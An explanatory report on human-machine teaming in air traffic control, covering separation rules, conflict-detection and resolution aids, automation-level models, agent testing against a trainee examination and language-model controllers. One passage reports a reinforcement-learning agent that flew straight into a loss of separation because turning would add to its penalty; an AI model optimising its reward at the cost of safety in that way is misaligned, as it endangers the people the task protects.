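# Human-machine teaming in air traffic control: dividing tasks, sharing awareness and designing the interface

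## What controllers do and where machines help

Air traffic control is the ground-based service in which licensed controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic flowing in an orderly way. One or two controllers are responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. They give pilots in the sector clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as a new heading or level. Human-machine teaming is the sharing of this work between controllers and software. Some software only alerts controllers to a problem, some proposes a solution, and a few experimental systems handle flights by themselves. In this report, *aid* means any such software, whether or not it uses machine learning.

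Tactical aids help controllers keep aircraft apart minute by minute, while flow-management aids plan routes, schedules and the number of flights in each sector, minutes to hours ahead. A bad tactical answer can bring two aircraft too close almost at once, but a bad flow plan usually first causes delay, or more traffic in a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle, and there is normally time to change it. Evidence that an aid works well in one job is therefore only weak evidence that it would work well in the other.

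### One flight through a sector

An example in *Executive and Planner Controller*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, begins with an estimate for flight IVB995. The aircraft is at flight level 320 (roughly 32,000 feet), and its crew want level 400. The planner, one of the sector's two controllers, reads the flight's label on the display, looks at its path through the sector, and checks whether it can reach level 400 before it leaves.

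Next, the receiving sector's controller has to accept the flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control and writes its rules. Under the FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification*, the controller first confirms that the radar target is the aircraft being handed off. The controller must also issue any restrictions needed for safe entry before accepting the flight, because acceptance is the approval to enter.

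Safe separation is defined by minimum distances. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the usual en-route minimum at 5 nautical miles below flight level 600, and allows 3 miles in some designated areas up to level 230, where the surveillance is good enough. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to level 410 and 2,000 feet above that, with exceptions for aircraft that lack approval for the tighter spacing. British trainees learn the same figures, 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Meeting either minimum is enough, so two aircraft may cross directly over one another if 1,000 feet lie between them, and they may share a level if they stay 5 miles apart. A conflict is a predicted breach of both minimums at once, and a loss of separation is an actual one.

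Suppose another flight will cross IVB995's path at level 360, in the middle of the climb. Somebody has to notice, and the calculation is harder than it looks. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes two aircraft that will be 5 miles apart in 15 minutes, which is just enough separation at that moment. Because one is faster and the angle between their paths is unfavourable, the gap keeps shrinking after the crossing point and falls below 5 miles, so the controller has to act.

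Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe two standard responses taught in the basic course at NATS, the British air navigation company. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, or turn the other aircraft so that it passes behind, leaving the climb free. Trainees also learn to go beyond the minima and leave traffic so that it would stay separated even if nobody issued another instruction. An aid that saves fuel by relying on a well-timed turn four minutes from now may therefore respect every minimum and still seem dangerous to a controller, because the plan fails if the radio fails.

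Meanwhile, controllers coordinate with neighbouring sectors. Unless two controllers have agreed otherwise, each must keep aircraft at least 2.5 miles from the shared boundary (again below level 600), so that aircraft on opposite sides stay at least the required 5 miles apart even if neither controller knows what the other is doing. If a flight will only clip the corner of the next sector, the controller can arrange a "point out", in which the neighbour identifies the aircraft and approves its entry while the pilot stays on the first controller's frequency.

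When an aircraft leaves the sector, the controller hands it off to the next one. The controller must complete the handoff before the aircraft crosses the boundary, and must resolve any conflict in the old sector before sending the pilot to the new frequency. Once the handoff is under way, the transferring controller may not change the flight's path, level or speed without the receiving controller's spoken approval. Controllers pass much of the detail about a flight in writing. In the US en-route system, a fourth line in the aircraft's label can show codes such as H090 for a heading of 090 degrees, or S250+ for a speed of 250 knots or more. A controller who accepts the handoff is considered to have received that line, and the FAA makes that controller responsible for saying if anything in it is unclear.

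### The two-person team

European sectors usually split this work between an executive controller, also called the tactical controller, and a planning controller. The executive talks to the pilots and keeps aircraft in the sector separated. The planner works further ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each flight will enter and leave. The American names are radar position and radar associate.

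Controllers divide their work less strictly than their titles suggest. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* says "There are no absolute divisions of responsibilities" between positions, and the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people are working the sector. "Ensure separation" is the first duty listed for both the radar controller and the associate. The associate works the telephone lines, manages the flight data and uses the planning software, but may also accept a handoff for a busy colleague, who must be told immediately. SKYbrary describes an informal benefit as well, which is that the planner sometimes catches a slip in the executive's clearances and the executive sometimes sees a better plan than the planner's.

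Staffing patterns change too. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (SESAR JU), the European air traffic research partnership, has developed a position for a planner who supports up to two executives. According to SESAR JU's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, this planner can move the boundary between the two sectors to even out the workload. Controllers were therefore working in flexible roles well before anyone proposed software as a partner, and it is fair to expect the same flexibility from the software.

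### Aids by how far ahead they work

Short-term conflict alert projects current radar tracks a little way into the future and warns the controller if two aircraft look set to breach the minimum separation. Ground-based safety nets of this kind give up to two minutes' warning, according to SESAR JU. The alert does not propose a solution. Under the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, the controller must evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and, after consulting any other controller involved if time permits, take appropriate action. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for European air navigation, has issued guidelines on ground-based safety nets since 1998, according to SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL STCA Specification and Guidance Material* (2022).

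Medium-term conflict detection typically looks up to about 20 minutes ahead. Extending the radar track in a straight line is unreliable at that range because aircraft turn and climb, so the software works from each flight's plan. The American version is the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST). According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, it combines the current flight plan, forecast winds, aircraft performance and track data to predict each aircraft's trajectory, then checks the trajectories against each other and against restricted airspace. A planner can also test a change, such as a climb to flight level 400 for flight IVB995, by entering it as a trial plan and seeing whether it triggers an alert before anyone speaks to the pilot. If a pilot's request produces no alert, controllers should make every effort to grant it, unless it would cause problems in another sector.

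Under the same rules, controllers may use the tool's map of predicted trajectories for planning but not to separate aircraft, and a predicted position never replaces a radar position. An earlier edition of the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* describes a forerunner, the User Request Evaluation Tool, in almost identical words, and a notice from the FAA (2009) lists EDST among the terms for the new en-route computer system. US controllers have therefore had a conflict probe for most of the past two decades, at least.

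Resolution advisories go a step further by proposing a particular heading, level or speed that would remove the conflict, which the controller accepts, changes or rejects. (Pilots use the same phrase for the commands of their onboard collision-avoidance system, which is a separate, last-resort device.) Sources differ somewhat on how far such advice has reached daily operations. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that tools in service identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do, and that no system in use automates the controller's decisions. SKYbrary, however, describes a tactical controller tool, part of some control systems, which a controller switches on to check one pair of aircraft and which may suggest a turn for one or both. This is limited advice, given on request, about a pair the controller has already picked out. Nobody seems to contradict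 the British team's account that no software in use watches a whole sector, chooses which conflicts to solve and decides how to solve them.

Arrival sequencing software estimates when each aircraft heading for the same runway will get there, works out a landing order and a time for each flight, and shows the controller how much time each flight must lose or gain. Large airports have used such tools since the 1990s. Their advice is mostly about timing, so the controller still has to find the turns and speeds that will meet the times and keep the aircraft apart.

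Flow management has the longest planning horizon. Its planners compare expected traffic with the capacity of sectors and airports, and hold flights on the ground or reroute them when traffic would exceed that capacity. Computers have supported this work for decades too, and the newest tools, including the US routing tool SMART, are used here.

Aids that take over decisions about separation remain experimental. Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype, as the nearest to operation, and it runs on hand-written heuristics instead of recent machine learning. Their project tested two prototype agents in simulated traffic, one built on rules from interviews with experts and the other on numerical optimisation. They blame the slow progress of fifty years of research largely on academic work that has tended to simplify the task to suit the algorithm, so that a program can do well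 on a problem no controller has. They have a stake in this diagnosis because their paper offers a more realistic test, but it would explain why so much published success has led to so little in the control room.

### What a machine can take over

Aids differ in how much of the job they do, as well as in the time horizon over which they are useful. To describe how much an aid does, most researchers use the model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They start from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer has to choose which functions to automate and how far. They divide any task into four stages, each of which a machine can perform to a greater or lesser degree.

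| Stage | Less automated | More automated | Example from a sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting and ordering raw data | Filtering out what seems irrelevant | Radar tracks with labels |
| Analysing information | Extending one track forward | Combining many variables into one warning | Conflict alert, EDST |
| Deciding | The controller finds every option | The machine picks one | A suggested turn |
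| Acting | The controller speaks the clearance | The machine sends it | Automated handoff |

For the decision stage the paper uses a ten-step scale, which goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. In paraphrase:

1. The machine gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that one if the human approves.
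6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the human.
8. It acts, and tells the human only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if its program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 deserves the most attention because if the controller is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the system proceeds as if the controller had consented, whereas at level 5 it would do nothing.

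The main advantage of rating each stage separately, instead of using a single scale from manual to automatic, is that an aid can rate high on one stage and low on another. EDST does much of the analysis but leaves the decision to the controller. In an automated handoff, the controller decides that the flight should go and the computer transfers it.

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had used a similar scheme to say where automation should stop, but with three dimensions, because acquiring and analysing information were still combined. It recommended extensive automation for information. For decisions, it accepted high levels only where uncertainty and risk were low; elsewhere the machine should do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4. It also linked the last two stages by advising that when an aid offers a single answer, the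 controller should carry it out by hand or voice, because doing so encourages a review of its content. That reasoning is weaker when clearances go out by data link, the text connection between the ground system and the cockpit. If a single click both accepts an advisory and transmits it, the controller can send it with very little review.

The model is better for sorting aids than for predicting how people will use them. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions fit real-life observation poorly. Trial planning, for example, is classified as analysis, with the decision stage at level 1. But a planner who tries flight level 400, sees an alert, then tries 380 and sees none has used the machine to reach a decision.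 None of the model's ten steps describes this process, in which the human proposes an option and the machine warns of a problem.

### From tool to team

None of this yet amounts to teaming. A conflict probe does one fixed job, using little information about the controller and requiring the controller to know little about it. Researchers disagree on what "teaming" should mean. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, use it for partners with separate and usually fixed roles, and reserve "hybrid" for arrangements in which the roles shift as conditions change. Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues, in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, include shifting roles in teaming. Their example is CODA, a European system still under development that would take over tasks when it predicts that the controller will soon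 have too much to do. The broader usage seems better here because it matches how controllers already work together, as a team whose members can cover for one another.

Changeable roles are only one of the differences. Torsi and colleagues, drawing on Gary Klein and Edwin Hutchins, require that each side can predict and direct the other, and that the two share an awareness of the situation, meaning a common grasp of the traffic and where it is going. In a sector, much of this depends on knowing intentions. A radar associate who sits beside the radar controller hears a pilot receive a new heading and adjusts. The software has only what somebody has typed, so the FAA insists on timely entries. If the controller turns an aircraft by voice and enters nothing, the probe keeps testing the old plan. A controller, in turn, may see an advisory and have no idea what the aid will propose for the next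 flight.

Communication in both directions is meant to close these gaps. Torsi and colleagues imagine an aid that suggests a reroute and explains why: unforecast winds have created a 92% chance of conflict in seven minutes, and the new route would cut that to below 1% for 3% more fuel. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a controller would need to know in order to disagree intelligently. The controller may also know of turbulence or nearby military activity that the software does not model, and needs a way to communicate it. The current test agents are still far from this kind of exchange. Carvell and colleagues assess them on four of the six competencies that NATS trainees must show, which are safety, controlling, planning and coordination. They leave out communication and human factors for now, and the agents pass their instructions straight to the simulator. That is a sensible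 way to begin, but a pass would certify only that an agent can control traffic capably alone, and would give almost no evidence of how well it works with a colleague.

One objection to calling a machine a teammate is that it bears no responsibility. The FAA makes the sector team "as a whole" responsible for safe operation. After a loss of separation, investigators can ask the radar controller and the associate what they saw and why they acted as they did, and either may lose the right to work the position. Nothing comparable can happen to a conflict probe. On this view, calling the probe a teammate hides the fact that the controllers carry all the blame, and encourages them to rely on it as they would on a colleague with something to lose.

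The word "team" describes how work is coordinated, not who is responsible for it. An aid that supports prediction, direction and shared awareness is easier to work with, whatever its legal standing. Human teams also divide responsibility unevenly. The person in the flight data position belongs to the sector team, but the FAA's list of duties for that position does not include ensuring separation.

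This is probably a good enough defence of the vocabulary, but it does less to address the underlying worry, which returns once roles start to shift between controller and machine. Pham and colleagues want whichever of the two is more capable at a given moment to be in control, and they also want the controller to keep final authority. Both are possible while the software is drafting advisories. They are much harder to combine in a design like CODA, which Torsi and colleagues describe as able to relieve the controller of maintaining separation. The controller would still be responsible for those aircraft, but could use the authority to overrule the machine only with enough knowledge of the traffic it had been handling and enough time to act.

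## How an aid finds a conflict and proposes a solution

An aid that proposes clearances usually works in five steps. It gathers surveillance and flight-plan data, predicts where each aircraft will go, tests those predictions for conflicts, searches for clearances that would remove the conflicts, and ranks the clearances it finds. A conflict probe such as EDST also performs the first three steps. Each step uses the previous step's output without checking it, so an advisory can follow correctly from its inputs and still be wrong for the real traffic.

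### Predicting a conflict

*Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete chain of this kind, built for AWARE, a European project developing an assistant for en-route controllers. The tool takes in radar positions, flight plans, wind, sector boundaries and each aircraft's predicted position and level at successive times. It then compares every pair of aircraft up to 15 minutes ahead. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, which an ordinary desktop computer checks in under a second. The wider assistant uses machine learning, but this tool uses geometry and fixed rules.

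For each pair, the tool looks for the closest point of approach, the moment when the two aircraft are nearest to each other. If both fly straight at constant speed, the calculation is short. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. The time of closest approach is

t* = -(r·v)/(v·v)

and the distance at that time is |r + v t*|. If t* comes out negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and the present distance is the smallest. Real routes bend, so software applies the formulas to one straight segment at a time.

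Suppose A is at (0, 0) and flying east at 480 knots, while B is at (40, -36), in nautical miles, and flying north at the same speed and level. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so r is (40, -36) and v is (-8, 8). Then r·v is -608 and v·v is 128, so t* is 4.75 minutes. At that time B is 2 miles east and 2 miles north of A. The aircraft are 2.8 miles apart, which is a conflict.

Suppose that B is actually flying at 528 knots, 10% faster than predicted. The two aircraft then pass 5.4 miles apart and there is no conflict. If B is instead 10% slower than predicted, at 432 knots, both aircraft reach the same point after exactly five minutes. So when the predicted separation is 2.8 miles, an error of 48 knots in one aircraft's speed can mean that the alert is needless or that the aircraft are on a collision course. The position error from a steady speed error also grows with time,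 which is why Pérez-Castán and colleagues tie their 15-minute limit to the quality of the trajectory predictor. A poorer predictor produces more false and missed alerts, so the limit has to be shorter.

Prediction error does even more harm to advice. Suppose the aid proposes that A turn 5 degrees right to pass behind B. At the predicted speeds, the aircraft would pass 5.2 miles apart, which meets the minimum, and the turn would add very little distance to A's route. But if B is flying at 432 knots, they would pass only 2.6 miles apart. A 10-degree turn gives 7.5 miles at the predicted speeds and 5.1 miles if B is flying at 432 knots. A search that only minimises extra distance will pick the 5-degree turn, so the designer has to make the search penalise thin margins or add a buffer to the minimum.

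Height needs separate treatment because the vertical separation minimum is much smaller than the horizontal one. A vertical gap of 500 feet is only 0.08 nautical miles, so plain three-dimensional distance would be misleading. The AWARE tool rescales height so that 1,000 feet counts the same as 5 miles. It also marks pairs that will pass within 10 miles at the same level, since controllers want to monitor these even when no conflict is expected.

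### Searching for a clearance

An aid that proposes a solution has to choose from many possible instructions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that controllers usually give headings in 5-degree steps and can choose from about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That makes 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft and about two million for a pair, even without speed or timing. The methods differ mainly in how they reduce this number.

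Hand-written rules cut it by trying only what a controller would try. The AWARE tool considers five kinds of manoeuvre:

- climbing early to the planned cruising or exit level
- flying direct to a later waypoint
- staying level until the other aircraft has passed
- stopping a climb or descent short of the conflict
- moving up or down by 1,000 or 2,000 feet

The aid recalculates the trajectory for each candidate solution, tests it for conflicts with all other traffic, and ranks those that pass. Solutions that cause no later conflict and need no further instruction come first, then those that save distance or fuel.

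In one test, which used Swiss traffic with altered entry times, an aircraft cruising at level 370 was two minutes from its closest approach to another that was descending to the same level. A third aircraft at level 380 prevented the first from climbing and the second from levelling off, and other traffic blocked lower levels for the second. The only remaining options were to send the first aircraft direct to one of two later waypoints, and the tool chosen by AWARE's designers ranked the nearer one higher. Both waypoints were in the next sector, however, so the controller would have had to coordinate with that sector with two minutes left. Nine controllers who discussed the tool after trials at Malmö in November 2025 said that neighbouring sectors often work to different minimums, and that some arrangements between them are informal and not in any written agreement, so a programmer may not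 know about them.

Hawk is the rule-based agent that Carvell and colleagues tested for the British research partnership Project Bluebird. Its rules draw on the expert interviews, instructors' comments and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time spent below cruising level. If two aircraft need to swap levels, for example, Hawk can turn both so that they pass side by side while one climbs and the other descends. Such rules are easy to inspect, but according to Kent and colleagues, their weakness is that they rely on the assumption that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar geometry will be safe, when it may create a worse conflict further on.

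Falcon, the second Bluebird agent, represents each flight's plan as a sequence of waypoints and levels and optimises the plans with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm generates a batch of candidates, scores them, and creates the next batch by varying the better ones. This can find solutions that no rule-writer thought of. But someone has to define good controlling as a score, and Kent and colleagues consider controllers' preferences for tidy headings and standard flows very hard to include. Optimised routes often satisfy every constraint but still look erratic to the controller who has to read them out.

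Kent and colleagues designed a third agent, Mallard, to combine readable rules with a simulation of their consequences. Mallard needs airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so that its sideways choices shrink from 72 headings to a few lanes. It works as follows:

1. Mallard gives every aircraft its most efficient plan and simulates the sector up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and in pilots' response times. It also simulates 15 minutes of radio failure, during which no aircraft receives another instruction.
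2. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's headings, relative speed and vertical movement.
3. It looks up a ranked list of remedies for that class. For two aircraft meeting head-on at one level, the list begins with moving both into side lanes, followed by sending one of them lower.
4. It changes only the part of the plan that caused the conflict, and simulates the whole sector again.
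5. If a conflict remains, it repeats the process, up to three remedies deep. When it gets stuck, it undoes the last change and tries the next remedy on the list.

Mallard uses a tree search with backtracking and stops at the first plan that keeps all the aircraft safely separated, even if a shorter one exists. If it finds no such plan, it sends the conflicting pair to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Its plans tie each instruction to an event, such as the moment two aircraft have passed each other, so a headwind delays the instruction without making it wrong.

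Mallard looks the most promising of the three designs but is the least tested. Kent and colleagues report encouraging walkthroughs with British controllers and early trials on a few simple scenarios. Its safety check can also be no better than the simulator it relies on.

Learning methods do not need hand-written remedies. In behaviour cloning, a model trains on recorded traffic situations and the clearance a controller gave in each, then predicts what a controller would do in a new one. Chen, Ren and colleagues cite 2024 work of this kind by Guleria and colleagues in *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*. The method is appealing because its advice should look familiar to controllers. But good controllers prevent most difficult situations early, so the records probably contain the fewest examples of the cases where advice would matter most.

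Reinforcement learning needs no records, because the agent tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) applies it to low-altitude traffic, where the agent can tell aircraft to slow down, hold their speed or speed up. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how the reward is set. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues penalised an agent for losing separation and, more lightly, for turning. When a loss of separation looked unavoidable within one time step, the agent often flew straight on, because turning would only have added to the penalty. To get it to turn, they had to add partial credit for increasing the distance between aircraft.

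Kent and colleagues also object that reinforcement learning produces policies that are hard to verify, and that agents that can choose any heading or speed tend to issue so many tiny corrections that no controller could read them out over the radio. A recent technique merges these corrections into single instructions, but it does not make the policies easier to verify.

### Mapping the manoeuvres that stay clear

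An aid can also calculate every manoeuvre that would work, a set researchers call the solution space, and let the controller choose. In the example above, assuming B flies at its predicted speed, the formulas can test each possible heading for A. Headings from about 073 to just under 095 degrees bring the aircraft within 5 miles of each other, and the headings on either side of that band are clear. A display can shade the band. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht control centre, which handles upper airspace over the Netherlands and other areas, put a display based on this idea, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, into service in 2024.

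Such displays generally handle simple changes, with at most one turning point. Zou and colleagues extend the method to routes with several. Their planner lays a grid with 2.5-mile cells over the sector and removes the cells that the aircraft cannot usefully fly to next, namely those that would

- delay it by more than five minutes
- lie less than 10 miles away
- require a turn of more than 60 degrees
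- lie behind closed airspace or a conflict zone

The fastest version finds the conflict zones by calculating, for each heading, when the distance between the two aircraft, |r + v t|, first falls to 5 miles. The points where this happens form a curve. In one pass over the grid, the planner removes every cell that a straight line from the aircraft can reach only by crossing that curve. The remaining cells are the solution space for the next turning point. A*, a standard search method, picks the cell with the lowest sum of time flown so far and straight-line time to the exit, and the process repeats from that cell.

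The team tested the planner on a simulated Dutch sector with 20 aircraft at one level, in a deliberately complex arrangement. The fastest version took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per aircraft and found a clear route for 98.95% of them, or 91.25% when it could use only one turning point. That is fast enough that a controller could drag a route around the screen and see the consequences at once.

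The planner assumes constant speed, instant turns and no prediction error, and it ignores climbs and descents. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to allow for the errors, as controllers do. They also tried rewarding routes that keep aircraft further apart. In the 20-aircraft scenarios, weighting distance heavily raised the average delay from 13 to 74 seconds and the average separation by only about 2 miles, because each aircraft had to fit around those planned before it. No controllers have yet used the planner in an experiment, so its practical value is still unknown.

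### Allowing for delay

An advisory takes effect only after a controller has read it, made a decision and spoken to the pilot, and the pilot has responded. In the worked example, the 5-degree turn gives 5.2 miles if A turns at once but 4.9 miles if A turns 30 seconds later, which is a loss of separation. The AWARE tool guards against this by calculating each candidate with delays of 0, 15 and 30 seconds. It counts a solution as conflict-free only if all three versions stay clear, so the 5-degree turn would have failed this check. After 30 seconds, the tool recalculates.

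Chen and colleagues plan the controller's time as well as the aircraft's route. Each solution needs two instructions, a turn off the route and a later turn back towards the sector exit. For every solution, the method reserves 2.76 seconds for the decision and 17.74 seconds of radio time around each turn. These blocks must not overlap with each other or with the controller's already scheduled tasks, because a controller can't talk to two crews at once.

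The method also allows for pilots turning a little early or late. It predicts a new path for each of ten cases, which differ in which turns the aircraft has made and whether it made them before or after the recommended point. If an aircraft has missed its turn, for instance, the new path has it turning immediately. The software updates its advice every five seconds. When several turning points would work, it weighs the delay against a robustness index, which measures how far the turning point could shift on the grid in any direction and still be safe.

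In simulations of a square sector with sides of 100 miles, the method resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which is twice the highest density seen in practice, according to the paper. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3% lower than that of a version that ignored the controller's time. Published success rates for methods that assume instant action are probably too high by a similar margin in heavy traffic. Even this method may be optimistic, because the 2.76 seconds, which come from research on controllers' reaction times, are long enough to accept an advisory but hardly long enough to check it.

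### Testing agents with the trainee examination

Simulated success rates are weak evidence of whether an agent controls traffic in a way that professionals would accept. Project Bluebird therefore put Hawk and Falcon through the practical examination from the five-month basic course at NATS. The course has about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, which Carvell and colleagues rebuilt in their own simulator. Agents could run the practice exercises freely, but the team held back the examination exercises, as the college does with trainees.

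Each agent controlled three 30-minute examination exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and marked every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports together and gave the final grades. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. Small isolated errors rarely fail a candidate, though a pattern of errors may.

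| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Below standard | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

In January, Hawk did not plan far enough ahead. Three aircraft missed the exit levels agreed with neighbouring sectors, and the assessor found that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider situation. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level. Falcon's aircraft had reached their exit levels from the start, because its optimiser treats them as a constraint. Falcon did worse than Hawk on controlling technique because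 it chose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach.

The safety grades are the most informative. Both agents failed, although the assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either. They did not build in the fail-safe separation that trainees learn to provide, which has to hold whatever the wind and however slowly the pilot reacts. Hawk's report lists one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure this kind of separation. A test that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. Mallard's simulated radio failure addresses this fault, but Mallard has not yet taken the full examination.

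Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors could mark software agents consistently. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 replayed runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), and they marked agents about as consistently as trainees. That level of agreement is respectable for a judgement of technique, but low enough to justify having an assessor who reads all the reports.

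A pass would show that experienced instructors consider an agent's technique sound by the standard they apply to beginners. That would be a real achievement, but far from proof that the agent is safe to use. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to two losses an hour. Examiners can reasonably assume that a trainee who handles three exercises sensibly will handle a fourth, but they have much less reason to assume this of software. The test is also easier in places than the trainees' version. The simulator updates the flight records automatically, and the team fixes the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and can switch off the wind for agents that cannot cope with it. The paper describes only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk's improvement may partly reflect feedback on the same scenarios.

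### Language models as controllers

Since 2024, researchers have also tried large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the controller's role. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024) proposed agents that resolve conflicts by calling functions in a traffic simulator. Xue and colleagues describe tests of such agents with up to four aircraft, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did best.

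Their own agent uses GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, tuned by reinforcement learning. It had to steer one aircraft past five others to a waypoint, choosing among five heading changes. It succeeded in up to 96.1% of cases, compared with 65.9% for a baseline. The agent received distances and angles in a fixed English template, so the result is better evidence for reinforcement learning than for any understanding of language. A second agent correctly translated 71% of controllers' phrases into simulator commands.

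In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to keep delivery drones apart by changing their speed. They trained it on more than 38,000 examples, with answers supplied by if-then rules. The tuned model had far fewer near-collisions than the untuned one. A version tuned by reinforcement learning was less robust around drones that followed a different policy. The if-then rules are an obvious alternative to the model, since they take less computation to run and are easier to check.

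Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, tested how well language models could give a controller's radio replies. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a light aircraft's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay and had nine models answer the pilot's 36 transmissions. Another language model, GPT-5.5, graded the most lifelike replies on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave them about 4.1 for brevity and callsign handling, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert regraded 180 replies and scored them about a point higher, but also rated correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which weakens the check.

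Stricter prompts made the models' replies worse. Under the most detailed prompt, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each such reply in the dialogue made the next more likely. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's removed most of the decline.

Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping language models out of the control loop for now and using them to draft routine transmissions or support training. The models in their experiment had only the radio dialogue, with no radar picture, flight paths or current weather, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall in correctness to that missing information. Stronger models have appeared since and might well score higher on the same test, but they would still lack that information.

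## Dividing the work by function or by flight

Designers can divide a sector's work between controller and software by function or by flight. In a division by function, the software does one part of the job, such as finding conflicts, for every aircraft, and the controller does the rest. In a division by flight, the software does the whole job for some aircraft and the controller does it for the others. Most aids in service divide the work by function. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre is working towards dividing it by flight.

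The case for dividing by function is that software is already good at some steps, such as checking every pair of aircraft for conflicts. The worry is that the steps depend on each other. A controller who scans the traffic for conflicts also learns where each aircraft is and what it will need next, and may use that knowledge to solve the conflict well.

### Taking detection away from the controller

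NASA's Airspace Operations Laboratory tested this in May 2015, in the second of three simulation studies. The first, in March, had concentrated on detection. Eight retired FAA en-route controllers, averaging about 25 years' experience, each worked a simulated high-altitude sector alone. Four more retired controllers ran the surrounding airspace, and 12 people played the pilots. After a day of training, the participants spent three days on 20 runs, each lasting 20 or 60 minutes. Traffic peaked at 18 aircraft, a normal load, in some runs and at 22 in others. The study tested five divisions of labour, but the most informative comparison is between two of them.

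In one condition, controllers found and resolved conflicts themselves, as they do today, and made a keyboard entry whenever they thought they had found one. In the other, the display hid all traffic until the software predicted a conflict. It then showed every aircraft, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict. The display hid the traffic again when no predicted conflict remained.

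In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues measured the time from detection to the clearance that resolved the conflict. Controllers who had watched the traffic were more often quick to issue that clearance. But when Mercer, Gabets and colleagues looked at the 60-minute runs alone in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, the difference almost vanished, so most of it must have come from the short runs. They suggest that controllers were fresher and more engaged in the short runs.

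| Measure | Traffic hidden until a conflict | Traffic always visible |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved within 30 seconds, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Same, both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| Same, at least one climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |
| Resolved within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to resolve, 60-minute runs | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Workload on a scale of 1 to 6, 60-minute runs | 1.9 | 2.8 |
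| Questions about the traffic answered correctly, 60-minute runs | 72% | 76% |
| Time to a correct answer, 60-minute runs | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

In the 60-minute runs, controllers who could see the traffic all the time were quick at least as often as the others but took 23 seconds longer on average. The difference in averages was not statistically significant. Screen recordings suggest they took longer because they sometimes delayed a clearance on purpose to fit it into a larger plan. They resolved many conflicts less than 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. Controllers with the hidden display rarely waited that long and mostly acted just after the traffic appeared, a style Mercer and colleagues call "see and fix". Response time is therefore a poor measure of how well someone resolves conflicts, since a long delay can result from either confusion or good planning.

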